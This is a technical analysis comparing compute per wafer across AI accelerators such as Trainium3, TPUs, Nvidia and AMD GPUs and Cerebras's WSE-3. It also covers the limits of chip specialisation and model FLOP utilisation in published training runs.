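A fourfold difference in multipliers between BF16 and FP8 is plausible because an FP8 multiplier needs much less circuitry. BF16 numbers have seven fraction bits and an implied leading bit, so multiplying two of them takes 8 × 8 = 64 one-bit products. FP8 numbers with three fraction bits take 4 × 4 = 16, so four FP8 multipliers need about as much of this circuitry as one BF16 multiplier. Amazon may have gained much of the extra FP8 speed by splitting its existing BF16 multipliers into four parts instead of two, although it hasn't published the circuit. Doubling the BF16 grid would have meant doubling the multipliers, which take up the most chip area in the grid.

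The newer process must still have helped, because more FP8 multipliers need more adders and wiring. Patel and colleagues also credit efficient floor planning, custom-designed circuit cells and better power delivery. No public data show how much each factor contributed.

The move to N3P may even have reduced BF16 compute per wafer. Patel and colleagues reported in December 2025 that defects on N3P were declining more slowly than expected. If the defect density were 0.15 per square cm instead of the assumed 0.1, Trainium3's yield would fall to about 59%. A Trainium3 wafer would then provide 72 PFLOP/s in FP8 and 19 in BF16, compared with 23 in BF16 for a Trainium2 wafer (calculated).

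How Trainium3 compares with Nvidia's systems also depends on the number format. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator competing directly against Blackwell Ultra* lists almost the same dense FP8 peak for a 144-chip UltraServer as for a rack of 72 B300s, about 360 PFLOP/s. The Nvidia rack is almost twice as fast in BF16 and three times as fast in FP4. The UltraServer's compute dies would take about 4.2 wafers and the Nvidia rack's about 3.7 (calculated).

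### Why Amazon may accept flat BF16 speed

The lack of BF16 improvement has little effect on Anthropic, Trainium's most important outside customer. Patel and colleagues argue that Anthropic has the skill to train in FP8, while the average developer only knows how to train in BF16. For developers who train in BF16, the more expensive N3P wafer brings better memory and links but no faster matrix multiplication.

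Trainium3's lack of faster FP4 arithmetic matters least in text generation, where memory bandwidth is usually the limit. The chip can store weights in 4 bits, which halves the memory traffic for weights compared with FP8, and convert them to FP8 on the chip before multiplying.

Trainium3's lack of hardware arithmetic for Nvidia's 4-bit format could matter more in training. Patel and colleagues report that some leading Western labs already use that format for the forward pass, while keeping the backward pass in longer formats. But the forward pass accounts for only about a third of training arithmetic, so doubling its speed would shorten the calculation by at most a sixth (calculated). Amazon would lose much more if developers learned to run the backward pass in FP4 as well.

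Amazon improved the memory more than the BF16 arithmetic in Trainium3. The chip still has four HBM stacks, but they are taller and faster, which raises capacity from 96 to 144 GiB and bandwidth from 2.9 to 4.9 TB/s. To run at full BF16 speed, Trainium2 has to perform 230 operations for every byte it reads from memory, and Trainium3 has to perform 137 (calculated). The 2024 analysis gives a range of 300 to 560 for Google's Trillium and Nvidia's H100 and GB200. It suggests that a low ratio may suit mixture-of-experts models, which read many weights but use each one less often. A chip with a low ratio has low peak compute per wafer but should get closer to that peak on such models.

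Power probably limited the design too, since Amazon doubled FP8 speed within the same power budget and area. Its efficiency figures are hard to interpret, because Amazon reports a 40% improvement on one page and a fourfold improvement for UltraServers in the launch announcement.

Cost and speed of delivery may explain the rest. According to Patel and colleagues, Amazon's main hardware goal is to get systems running as early as possible at the lowest total cost, not to maximize performance per wafer. Amazon kept the old package layout and its cheap organic interposers. It also rejected a version from the chip designer Marvell that would have put the external links on a separate die, which might have freed some N3P area for arithmetic. It did so largely because Marvell had been slow to deliver Trainium2.

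The strategy seems to be working for inference. In *AWS Challenger*, Chen, Shan and Gao (2026) replayed real coding-agent sessions on several systems and found that Trainium3 delivered more performance per dollar than any other accelerator except Nvidia's Vera Rubin. That result reflects Amazon's low costs as well as the chip's design, so it isn't evidence that Trainium3 uses silicon efficiently.

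Despite its name, Trainium has mostly been used for inference. *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* (Chen and Patel, 2026) explains that researchers constantly try new model designs, which requires broader software support than running a finished model. Chen and Patel tested Trainium3 for several weeks and found that its training software had improved a lot but was still far less mature than Nvidia's.

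### Trainium4

Amazon raised its targets for Trainium4 in December 2026. Haranas (2026), in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*, reports that the chip should have ten times Trainium3's FP4 compute, five times its memory bandwidth and twice its memory capacity. A year earlier, the targets were six times Trainium3's FP4 speed and three times its FP8 speed. Amazon expects systems to enter production in the second half of 2027.

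Ten times 2,517 TFLOP/s is about 25 PFLOP/s in FP4, if the new figure is dense. Compute per wafer also depends on die area, which Amazon hasn't announced. Patel and colleagues expected eight HBM stacks instead of four, which suggests a package with about twice the silicon. Assuming Trainium3's yields, a wafer would provide roughly 430 PFLOP/s in FP4 if the silicon area doubled and 860 if it stayed the same. Nvidia's Rubin provides about 680.

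Amazon hasn't given a BF16 peak, and the announcement doesn't include a new FP8 figure. If the old FP8 target still holds, Trainium4 will reach about 7.6 PFLOP/s in that format, less than a third of its FP4 speed. A developer who trains in FP8 would then see a threefold rather than tenfold improvement per chip.

AI agents contributed to the higher target, according to 智东西's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026), a Chinese report from the same conference. The agents ran hundreds of experiments on a key training circuit, discarding any design that failed a formal check of its function. In less than a week, they made the circuit 30% more energy-efficient. On a chip limited by power, such savings allow more multipliers to run at full speed, which can raise compute per wafer without a new manufacturing process. The savings can't account for the target's entire 67% increase, from six to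 ten.

### Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Tesla

Microsoft's Maia 200 is an inference chip. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) lists it with more than 140 billion transistors on a TSMC 3 nm process, and peaks of 5 PFLOP/s in FP8 and more than 10 in FP4. TSMC's 3 nm processes fit at most about 215 million transistors into a square mm, so the chip needs at least 650 square mm of silicon. The table assumes one die of 800 square mm and the H100's yields, which gives 210 PFLOP/s per wafer in FP8, with a range of about 145 to 285. This estimate would change if the package holds two dies. Even the bottom of the range is well above Trainium3's central figure of 86.

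Meta also uses its own chips mainly for inference and buys Nvidia GPUs to train its largest models. Tom's Hardware lists 6 PFLOP/s in FP8 for the MTIA 400 and 10 for the MTIA 500, which Meta plans to deploy widely in 2027. The MTIA 500 has chiplets arranged two by two, but their areas and transistor counts are not public, so any per-wafer figure would be a guess.

OpenAI is developing chips with Broadcom on 3 nm and 2 nm processes. One of them, Jalapeño, already appears in the inference benchmark that Chen and colleagues use, but this doesn't show whether the chip is also meant for training. Peak speeds and die areas for OpenAI's chips are not available.

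Tesla's D1 is the clearest example of a chip designed specifically for training. It reached 362 TFLOP/s in BF16 on TSMC's 7 nm process, and Tesla disclosed a die area of 645 square mm. Assuming the same yields as the H100, a wafer of D1s would provide about 19 PFLOP/s, compared with 12 for a wafer of Nvidia's A100s on a similar process (calculated). The D1 had no HBM beside the die, which saved area on memory controllers but made the chip harder to use for large models. Tesla disbanded the team in August 2025 and now relies on Nvidia for training.

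### Cerebras's wafer-sized chip

Cerebras, an American chip company, makes one chip from each wafer. Its WSE-3, introduced in 2024 on a TSMC 5 nm process, is a 46,225 mm² square with 900,000 small cores. The chip's peak dense compute is therefore almost the same as its compute per wafer.

Cerebras advertises 125 PFLOP/s for the WSE-3, three times as much as a wafer of H100s in BF16. According to Cerebras, each core performs eight 16-bit multiply-and-add steps per cycle, or 7.2 million across the whole chip. The advertised figure can't be a dense peak, because reaching it at that rate would take a clock speed of 8.7 GHz. At 1.1 GHz, the speed of the previous generation, the dense peak is about 16 PFLOP/s (calculated). The advertised figure is about eight times as high, which would fit a calculation that assumes seven of every eight numbers are zero and the cores skip them all.

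A WSE-3 wafer therefore provides about 40% of the dense 16-bit compute of a wafer of H100s, and about 70% of that of a wafer of Trainium2s. Defects don't explain the gap. At 0.1 defects per square cm, the chip would have around 46, but each would usually disable only one tiny core, and spare cores and links can take over. The WSE-3 also uses more of the wafer's area than working H100 dies do, 65% compared with 47%.

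Cerebras gets less arithmetic from a wafer than Nvidia does because its WSE-3 has fewer multipliers and runs them more slowly. The WSE-3 performs 7.2 million steps per cycle at 1.1 GHz, while the 40.7 working H100s from one wafer together perform 11 million at 1.83 GHz.

Memory takes up much of the missing area. The WSE-3 holds 44 GB of SRAM, a fast memory built into the chip. At 0.021 square micrometres per bit, the memory cells alone occupy about 7,400 square mm, or 16% of the chip. On the same basis, Trainium2's main on-chip buffer occupies only about 4% of its compute silicon (both shares are calculated). The true share on the WSE-3 is much larger, because every core has its own small memory with its own control circuits. Cerebras has said that memory took up about half of each core in the previous generation.

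Wiring and control take up more of the chip. Every core has a router that passes data to its neighbours, along with circuits that fetch and decode instructions. These serve just eight multipliers, whereas the control circuits in a Trainium core serve a grid of 16,384.

In return, Cerebras gets much more memory bandwidth, about 21,000 TB/s for the whole chip, compared with about 100 TB/s for the 34 Trainium2s from one wafer. The Trainium2s have far more memory, however, at roughly 3.3 TB in total (calculated). Its bandwidth makes the WSE-3 well suited to generating text quickly, and Peake notes in *AI Chip Architectures* that Cerebras now runs inference for OpenAI. The WSE-3 also needs no HBM, so an inspector who identified AI chips by their HBM would miss it.

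*The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) describes Amazon's new Trainium3SR as an inference chip built around SRAM. According to 智东西, Amazon's Ergo language model generates up to 2,200 word fragments per second on this chip, compared with just over 400 on Trainium3. Amazon plans to use Trainium3 or Trainium4 to process the prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and Trainium3SR to generate the answer.

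## Comparing chips made on the same process

Google's Ironwood has a peak speed per package about 10% lower than Nvidia's Blackwell, according to Patel and colleagues, yet a wafer of Ironwoods provides nearly 60% more BF16 compute than a wafer of B200s. This advantage may come from a newer process rather than specialisation, since Ironwood probably uses TSMC's N3 family, while the B200 uses the older N5 family. Nvidia's Rubin also uses N3, and a wafer of Rubins matches a wafer of Ironwoods in BF16 compute and provides more than twice as much in FP8.

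Among chips from the same process family, custom AI chips have no consistent advantage over GPUs.

### Compute per wafer in each process class

The table groups the earlier estimates by process. The last two columns show each chip's figure divided by that of the Nvidia chip at the top of its group. These ratios assume the same defect density for every chip in a group. Their ranges reflect uncertainty about die area for the custom chips, packaging for the B200, and yields and base-die sizes for AMD's chips.

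| Chip | BF16, PFLOP/s per wafer | FP8, PFLOP/s per wafer | BF16 ratio | FP8 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **7 nm class** | | | | |
| Nvidia A100 | 12 (9–16) | – | 1 | – |
| TPU v4 | 15 (11–21) | – | 1.2 (1.2–1.6) | – |
| **5 nm class** | | | | |
| Nvidia H100 | 40 (29–50) | 81 (58–100) | 1 | 1 |
| Nvidia B200 | 48 (34–60) | 97 (68–120) | 1.2 (1.1–1.3) | 1.2 (1.1–1.3) |
| AMD MI300X, compute dies only | 75 (65–81) | 150 (130–162) | 1.9 (1.6–2.0) | 1.9 (1.6–2.0) |
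| AMD MI300X, with base dies | 25 (20–37) | 50 (40–74) | 0.6 (0.5–0.9) | 0.6 (0.5–0.9) |
| TPU v5p | 23 (15–33) | 23 (15–33) | 0.6 (0.4–0.8) | 0.3 (0.2–0.4) |
| TPU v6e (Trillium) | 45 (31–66) | 45 (31–66) | 1.1 (0.8–1.7) | 0.6 (0.4–0.8) |
| Trainium2 | 23 (14–33) | 44 (27–64) | 0.6 (0.4–0.8) | 0.5 (0.4–0.8) |
| **3 nm class** | | | | |
| Nvidia Rubin | 77 (54–97) | 338 (236–424) | 1 | 1 |
| AMD MI355X, compute dies only | 144 (125–156) | 289 (250–312) | 1.9 (1.6–2.0) | 0.9 (0.7–0.9) |
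| AMD MI355X, with base dies | 39 (29–64) | 78 (58–128) | 0.5 (0.4–0.8) | 0.2 (0.2–0.4) |
| TPU v7 (Ironwood) | 76 (42–103) | 151 (84–206) | 1.0 (0.6–1.4) | 0.4 (0.3–0.6) |
| Trainium3 | 23 (14–33) | 86 (53–124) | 0.3 (0.2–0.4) | 0.3 (0.2–0.4) |

In the 7 nm class, the TPU v4 provides at least 21% more BF16 compute per square mm than the A100. Its lead per wafer is less certain because it depends on yield. If every defect ruined a v4 die, the two chips would provide equal compute per wafer (calculated).

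In the 5 nm class, the v5p and Trainium2 provide less compute per wafer than the H100 in both BF16 and FP8, even at the smallest die sizes consistent with the evidence. Trillium and the H100 are too close to rank in BF16, but the H100 is clearly ahead in FP8 because Trillium runs FP8 no faster than BF16.

The 3 nm class looks much the same. Ironwood and Rubin tie in BF16, Rubin leads clearly in FP8, and Trainium3 is well behind Rubin in both. If Ironwood in fact uses N5, the right comparison would be with the B200, and Ironwood would have a sizeable BF16 lead on the central estimates. That lead would nearly disappear with the largest plausible Ironwood die.

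AMD's BF16 results fall above or below the uncertainty range, depending on whether the base dies are counted. For the other chips, whether a chip is custom is a poor predictor of its compute per wafer. Trillium provides twice as much BF16 compute per wafer as the v5p, a larger gap than between Trillium and either Nvidia chip in its class.

### Large and small matrix units

TPUs have a few large matrix units, while GPUs have hundreds of small ones. In principle, the large units should save energy and area because they move less data per operation.

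Suppose a designer has room for 65,536 multipliers and arranges them in a single 256-by-256 grid. In each cycle, 256 input numbers enter the grid and 256 running totals leave it, so the grid performs 128 multiply-and-add steps for each number that crosses its edges. Splitting it into four 128-by-128 grids doubles the traffic, because the same number of multipliers now has twice the total perimeter.

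However, small grids fit small matrices better. The last column shows how full each arrangement would be when multiplying by a 300-by-300 matrix of weights, which the software must cut into grid-sized pieces.

| Arrangement of 65,536 multipliers | Numbers crossing the edges per cycle | Steps per number | Share of multipliers in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 256-by-256 grid | 512 | 128 | 34% |
| Four 128-by-128 grids | 1,024 | 64 | 61% |
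| Sixteen 64-by-64 grids | 2,048 | 32 | 88% |

All the figures are calculated. In a similar comparison by two Google engineers, Norrie and Patil (2020), the share of multipliers kept busy was 1.6 times as high with four 128-by-128 grids as with one 256-by-256 grid, and 1.7 times as high with sixteen 64-by-64 grids. Going from four grids to sixteen therefore gains very little. It also takes more area, because the wiring around such small grids needs more room than the multipliers do.

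Large language models have changed this trade-off. A 10,000-by-10,000 table of weights would use 95% of the multipliers in 256-by-256 grids (calculated), so Google had good reason to return to that size in Trillium.

Even a full grid can be idle while new weights load. Google's first TPU needed 256 cycles to load a set of weights, and it loaded the next set while multiplying with the current one. With 256 or more inputs, the multiplication takes at least as long as the loading, so the grid never has to wait. With only 64 inputs, the multiplication takes 64 cycles, so the grid is busy at most a quarter of the time (calculated). This idle time is a common problem in text generation.

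Nvidia's first matrix units, introduced in 2017, were tiny by comparison. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) explains that each unit multiplied two 4-by-4 matrices and added a third in every cycle. That is 64 multiply-add steps for 64 numbers read or written, or one step per number (calculated). A GPU needs large register files, the memories right beside the arithmetic units, to keep such units supplied with data.

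The biggest saving from a large grid is in energy. According to Jouppi's *Architectures for the AI Era* (2025), a 256-by-256 grid uses each fetched number more than 100 times and cuts the energy overhead of each operation more than tenfold. This raises compute per wafer only if the designer uses the saved energy to add multipliers or run a faster clock.

### Where the die area goes

Matrix units provide nearly all of a chip's peak speed but occupy a minority of its area, even in a TPU. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) includes the floor plan of Google's first TPU, a 28 nm inference chip deployed in 2015. Computing circuits took up 30% of the die, including about a quarter of the die for the single matrix unit. Data buffers took up 37%, input and output 10%, and control 2%.

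Later TPUs needed more supporting circuitry. The links between chips took up 13% of the TPU v2, Google's first training chip. *TPUv4/4i*, a blog post that reproduces Google's floor-plan caption for the v4i, shows that one shared on-chip memory takes up 28% of that chip. Both leave less room for multipliers, but without them the multipliers would spend more time waiting for data.

The best die-photo analysis of a GPU covers Nvidia's GTX 980, a 2014 graphics card with no matrix units. *Accelerator Codesign as Non-Linear Optimization* (2017) found that 103 of the die's 398 square mm (26%) held memory controllers, external connections and the circuits that hand out work, including some used only for graphics. The same measurements imply that the card's 2,048 general arithmetic units took up 22% of the die, not counting their registers (calculated).

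Nvidia and AMD don't publish similar breakdowns for their AI chips, so the A100's has to be pieced together. The full die has 128 cores, and Nvidia enables 108 of them.

**64-bit arithmetic.** Neural networks hardly need this format. *A Hardware Evaluation Framework for Large Language Model Inference* (2023) estimates that one 64-bit arithmetic unit on the A100 occupies 7,116 square micrometres. The 4,096 ordinary 64-bit units on the full die would therefore occupy 29 square millimetres, or 4% of its area. The A100's matrix units can also multiply 64-bit numbers, at twice the rate of the ordinary units. If they use separate circuits for this, the share rises to 11%. Both percentages are calculated from the paper's estimate.

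**Matrix units.** If a multiplier's area is proportional to the number of one-bit products it computes, the A100's 16-bit multipliers take up about 5% of the die (calculated). Including the adders and wiring might double that share.

**On-chip memory.** According to *FHECore* (2026), the A100 has 40 MB of shared cache, and each core has 192 KB of local memory and a 256 KB register file. At 0.027 square micrometres each, a typical size at 7 nm, the memory cells alone would take up 2% to 3% of the die (calculated). The memory actually takes up several times more because registers use bigger cells and all memory needs wiring and control circuits.

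**Scheduling and control.** *DICE* (2026) proposes a GPU-like core that follows a schedule that software prepares in advance. Circuits adapted from a GPU's control and operand-handling logic take up 12% of this core. If cores occupy 60% of the die, as assumed earlier for the H100, similar circuits would take up about 7% of the A100. *DICE* also shows that a designer can't simply delete such circuits. It removes the GPU's schedulers, but the replacement hardware could make the core up to 11% larger overall.

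*Benchmarking the Nvidia GPU Lineage* (2021) counts 6,912 general arithmetic units in the A100, which means 8,192 on the full die. If each is a shrunken GTX 980 unit, together they would take up about 7% of the die (calculated, assuming that area halved between 28 and 16 nm). Neural networks need some of these units for the steps between matrix multiplications.

### The most that removing general-purpose circuitry could add

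The idea that specialisation multiplies compute per area comes from a time when GPUs had no matrix units. Google compared its first TPU with Nvidia's K80, both made at 28 nm. The TPU peaked at 92 trillion operations per second on a die of at most 331 square mm, while each K80 die, in the configuration Google used, peaked at 2.8 trillion on 561 square mm. The TPU provided at least 55 times as many operations per square mm (calculated). However, the TPU used 8-bit integers and the K80 used 32-bit floating-point numbers, which need far larger multipliers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of specialisation.

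Nvidia has since adopted the most important part of the TPU's design, the matrix unit. Each of Nvidia's matrix units performed 64 BF16 or FP16 multiply-adds per cycle in 2017, 256 in the A100, 512 in the H100 and 1,024 in Blackwell. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) calculates that an H100 core can do 16 times as many operations per cycle on its matrix units as on its general units. A custom chip can now improve on a GPU only by removing the remaining general-purpose circuitry.

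The table estimates how much of the A100 that would free. The "likely" column assumes that a custom chip still needs about half of the control and general arithmetic circuits. The "generous" column assumes that it needs none of them, and that the matrix units have separate 64-bit circuits. Both figures for graphics and other functions are guesses.

| Circuitry removed | Likely share of the A100 die | Generous share |
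|---|---|---|
| 64-bit arithmetic | 4% | 11% |
| Scheduling and control | 4% | 7% |
| General arithmetic | 4% | 7% |
| Graphics and other functions | 2% | 5% |
| Total | 14% | 30% |
| Resulting gain in compute per area | 1.16 times | 1.43 times |

The last row is 1 ÷ (1 − total). It assumes the designer divides the freed area among multipliers, memory and links in the same proportions as before. For a chip of this kind, specialisation would add between a sixth and two-fifths to compute per wafer.

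Real chips fit this estimate fairly well. The TPU v4 provides at least 1.21 times as much BF16 compute per square mm as the A100. Both full dies have 131,072 multipliers, so the v4 has at least 1.38 times as many per square mm. Some of that extra density comes from the v4's simpler multipliers, since a BF16 multiplier is about half the size of one for FP16, which the A100 also supports. Tesla's D1 has 1.5 times the A100's compute per square mm, slightly above the estimated range, but it has no HBM beside the die, so it isn't balanced in the same way.

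Peak compute per wafer can rise by much more if the designer gives up that balance. If matrix units occupy 10% of the A100, filling the freed 14% with more of them would raise the peak 2.4-fold (calculated). Each operation would have only 42% as much memory bandwidth, and the chip would need much more power. Google did something similar with the TPU v3, which has twice as many matrix units as the v2 on the same process. A tighter layout kept the growth in die area to 6%. The extra units and a faster clock together raised the peak 2.7-fold.

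GPU designers can make the same trade, as Nvidia did with Blackwell's larger matrix units, so it isn't an advantage of custom chips. Nvidia has also started to remove circuits that a custom chip would leave out, including most of the 64-bit arithmetic in the B300. The B300 has less of this circuitry than the A100, so a custom chip's possible advantage over it should be smaller.

### Diminishing returns to specialisation

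Research on other specialised chips found a similar pattern, with one large gain followed by much smaller ones. Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, separated the contribution of design from that of manufacturing with this formula:

specialisation return = total gain ÷ gain expected from better transistors

"The Accelerator Wall" calculates a chip's specialisation return by dividing its total performance gain by the gain expected from better transistors, which it estimates with a model based on the datasheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs. Between early and later generations of Bitcoin-mining chips, performance per square mm rose 510-fold. Better transistors accounted for a factor of 307, so the specialisation return was 1.7. The initial switch from CPUs to dedicated chips had brought a far greater improvement, but designers could make that switch only once. In video games,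 GPU frame rates rose as much as 16-fold, with average specialisation returns of 1.0 to 1.6.

Computer Architecture Today, a blog for chip researchers, attributes this partly to "computational confinement". When a calculation is fixed and simple, there are few ways to build it in hardware, and designers soon find a good one. Matrix multiplication is also simple, so one might expect AI chips to reach the same limit.

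The same formula applies to AI chips. The table uses peak speed per square mm as the gain and takes its transistor scaling factors from *Defying Moore*, an article about specialised chips on older processes. *Defying Moore* gives density gains of 1.8 from 7 to 5 nm and 1.6 from 5 to 3 nm, and speed gains of 1.45 and 1.13 for the same steps.

| Change | Total gain per square mm | Expected from the process | Specialisation return |
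|---|---|---|---|
| A100 to H100, BF16 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| H100 to Rubin, BF16 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| H100 to Rubin, FP8 | 4.4 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| TPU v4 to Ironwood, BF16 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| TPU v5p to Trillium, BF16 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The totals and returns are calculated, and those for TPUs depend on estimated die areas. The process factors are probably too high because on-chip memory shrinks less than logic. If so, the true returns are somewhat larger.

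In BF16, newer manufacturing explains most of the improvement from the A100 to Rubin and could explain all of it from the v4 to Ironwood. Trillium's doubling was partly a recovery, because the v5p started from an unusually low level. FP8 is the exception to the pattern of diminishing returns. Its gains depend on developers learning to train with shorter numbers, which changes the calculation and allows new hardware designs. Fuchs and Wentzlaff found similar gains in early neural-network designs on reprogrammable chips, where returns rose up to sixfold.

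*Defying Moore* objects that Fuchs and Wentzlaff's study lacks a concrete treatment of deep learning, and it presents a more optimistic case. It simulates a specialised 12 nm chip called Galileo that slightly exceeds the A100's 16-bit peak on a 498 square mm die. Galileo would provide 1.7 times as much compute per square mm as the A100, despite its older process. Essentially all of this advantage comes from Galileo's assumed clock of 2.4 GHz, compared with 1.4 GHz for the A100. But because of the older process, Galileo would have only about 40% as many transistors per square mm, so it would still do 2.5 times as much work per transistor per cycle (calculated).

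The estimate of 1.16 to 1.43 would be much too low if that result held in a real chip, but there are good reasons to doubt that it would. Galileo's area figure comes from models of individual components, and the design has two memory stacks where the A100 has five. Google and Tesla both built specialised chips at 7 nm, with more transistors to work with, and got only about 1.2 and 1.5 times the A100's compute per square mm. Galileo's advantage also shrinks against newer GPUs. A version enlarged to the reticle limit reaches 590 TFLOP/s, 22% less than the slower PCIe version of the H100.

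In *Area Bloating and the Future of Specialization*, Yu and Wentzlaff (2026) extend the earlier work to eight future process generations. They calculate that chip area would have to grow at least 78-fold by the last of these for performance to keep improving as it has in the past. They propose specialising less, by replacing several separate accelerators with one reconfigurable block. This would save the most area on chips whose accelerators run at different times, as in a phone. A training chip uses the same matrix units for nearly all of its arithmetic, so a shared block would save less area on it.

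## From peak ratings to training compute delivered

Training never reaches a chip's peak speed, and the shortfall differs between chips. *AXLearn* (2025), a paper on Apple's training software, reports results from training the same 70-billion-parameter model on three kinds of chip. Nvidia's H100s turned at best 47% of their BF16 peak into useful arithmetic, Google's v5p TPUs 68% and Amazon's Trainium2s 25%. At these rates, the H100's lead over the v5p in compute per wafer falls from nearly 80% to about 25%, and its lead over Trainium2 widens to more than threefold.

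### Model FLOP utilisation

The percentages above are model FLOP utilisation (MFU), the share of dense peak that a training run turns into the arithmetic the model requires:

MFU = tokens per second × FLOP per token ÷ (number of chips × dense peak per chip)

A token is a word fragment. The usual count of six FLOP per weight for each token leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares each token with others in the text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds a term for it:

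FLOP per token = 6 × weights + 12 × layers × width × sequence length

Meta's Llama 2 7B has 6.7 billion weights, 32 layers and a width of 4,096. With sequences of 4,096 tokens, it needs about 47 billion FLOP per token. In the *AXLearn* tests, 256 H100s processed 3.0 million tokens a second, or 1.4 × 10^17 useful FLOP per second out of a possible 2.5 × 10^17. The calculated MFU is therefore about 56%, close to the published 54.7%.

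Published MFU figures aren't all calculated the same way. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a large model from Reflection AI, leaves out attention because it made up only about 2% of the arithmetic in the main training run. In a 130-million-parameter model described in *ForgeTrain* (2026), attention made up 26.5%, so leaving it out would cut the MFU by about a quarter. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) calculates MFU for TPUs over only the time they spend on counted arithmetic, so time spent waiting doesn't lower the figure.

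The choice of peak matters even more. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) calculates MFU by dividing FP4 training speed by the BF16 peak. On a B300, a 60% MFU measured this way would be only 10% of the FP4 peak (calculated).

### Where the speed goes

Power is the first limit, because a chip's power use rises faster than its clock speed. Nvidia's and AMD's chips adjust their clocks from moment to moment to stay within their power limits, so they can't hold the speeds behind their peak ratings. Patel and colleagues report that in large matrix multiplications shaped to maximise speed, Hopper (the H100's generation) reached about 80% of its peak, Blackwell somewhere in the 70s, and AMD's MI300 series in the 50s to 60s. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) cites a similar ceiling for the H100, 794.5 of its 989 TFLOP/s.

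If a lower clock speed explains the whole loss, a busy H100 runs at about 1.47 GHz instead of 1.83 GHz (calculated). Some tests don't show this slowdown because they multiply matrices full of zeros, which switches fewer transistors and so uses less power. Power limits evidently matter in training too, since NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* attributes the B300's gains partly to a higher power limit that lets it sustain peak performance.

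With these measurements, AMD's lead over Nvidia on N5 wafers shrinks from 1.9 times to between 1.2 and 1.6 times (calculated). The H100 falls from 40 PFLOP/s per wafer to 32, and the MI300X falls from 75 PFLOP/s per N5 wafer to between 38 and 52.

Matrix units also wait for data. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) explains that ordinary monitoring software can still show a chip as busy while it waits for memory and its MFU drops. The operations between multiplications can also slow training. Reflection's engineers found that one such operation, which rescales the numbers between layers, took up so many of the GPU's cores that data transfers stalled. Replacing the program that performed it shortened each training step by 10%.

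Training a large model takes many chips, which adds waiting. Suppose four groups of chips each hold a quarter of a model's layers, and the software cuts each batch into 12 pieces. The last group can't start until the first piece has passed through the other three, and the first group runs out of work before the last one finishes. Each group works for 12 of 15 steps and is idle 20% of the time (calculated, counting only the forward pass). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts this loss at 15% to 25% for four groups, and says communication takes another 10% to 15% on 64 GPUs.

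Matrix shapes also matter, because small matrices leave large matrix units partly unused. *Neurograf v1* (2026) describes five models trained on the same four H100s. The smallest, with 160 million parameters, reached an MFU of 12%. Models with 560 million to 3.2 billion parameters reached 48% to 52%, but MFU was lower for the 6-billion-parameter model.

Together, these losses can make a chip with a higher peak rating train more slowly than one with a lower rating. *H2* (2025) tested four unnamed AI chips on a 100-billion-parameter model, using 256 chips of one kind at a time. The chip with the highest peak processed 99.5 tokens a second, compared with 143.7 for another chip. The chip with the highest peak was short of memory, so it had to move some data to the host computer and split each layer across more chips.

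### MFU in published training runs

The table collects results from 2025 and 2026. A dense model, unlike a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, uses all its weights for every token. A range for one model on a fixed number of chips covers results from different software packages. The AXLearn and Beam figures use BF16 peaks.

| Model | Chips | MFU | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, dense | 256 H100s | 30–55% | *AXLearn* |
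| Llama 2 7B, dense | 256 TPU v5ps | 47–66% | *AXLearn* |
| Llama 2 7B, dense | 1,024 Trainium2s | 24% | *AXLearn* |
| Llama 2 70B, dense | 512 H100s | 35–47% | *AXLearn* |
| Llama 2 70B, dense | 512 TPU v5ps | 64–68% | *AXLearn* |
| Llama 2 70B, dense | 1,024 Trainium2s | 25% | *AXLearn* |
| Qwen3 30B, MoE | 512 B200s | 19–20% | *AXLearn* |
| Qwen3 30B, MoE | 512 TPU v5ps | 31–32% | *AXLearn* |
| Apple production model, 70B | 256 to 4,096 TPUs | 63%, falling to 52% | *AXLearn* |
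| Apple production model, 150B | 8,192 to 32,768 TPUs | 41%, falling to 38% | *AXLearn* |
| Beam, 501B, MoE | 6,144 B300s | 21% | *Beam Model Technical Report* |

In some of these results, the kind of model affects MFU more than the kind of chip does. Switching from a 70-billion-parameter dense model to an MoE model cut the v5p's MFU from 68% to 32%. MoE models send each token to a few of many small sub-networks, so the matrices are smaller and more data has to travel between chips. Scale also affects MFU. Apple's 150-billion-parameter model had a lower MFU partly because Apple limited the batch size so that the model would still learn well on 32,768 chips.

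Custom chips and GPUs delivered similar shares of their peak compute in older training runs of dense models on thousands of chips. Google trained PaLM at 46% of peak on 6,144 TPU v4s in 2022, and Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B at 38% to 43% on 8,000 to 16,000 H100s in 2024.

Patel and colleagues assume an MFU of 30% for Nvidia's GPUs, which they call a rule of thumb, and suggest that skilled teams could reach 40% on Ironwood. Both figures are assumptions for a cost model, unlike their matrix-multiplication results. The 30% figure is low for dense models on a few hundred H100s and too high for the two MoE runs on Blackwell. Ironwood's assumed advantage, a ratio of 1.33, is easier to defend. The v5p's best MFU was 1.2 times the H100's on the 7-billion-parameter model, 1.4 times the H100's on the 70-billion-parameter model, and 1.6 times the B200's on the MoE model. Ironwood may not keep that advantage,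 because it has far more arithmetic throughput relative to its memory bandwidth than the v5p does.

### Time lost to failures

MFU usually leaves out the time when a run has stopped. Engineers account for that time separately with goodput, the share of total time spent on training steps that end up in the finished model. Beam's goodput was 77% over 21.9 days. Its average MFU was 18%, including slow running after restarts, so the GPUs put about 14% of their rated peak compute into the finished model (calculated).

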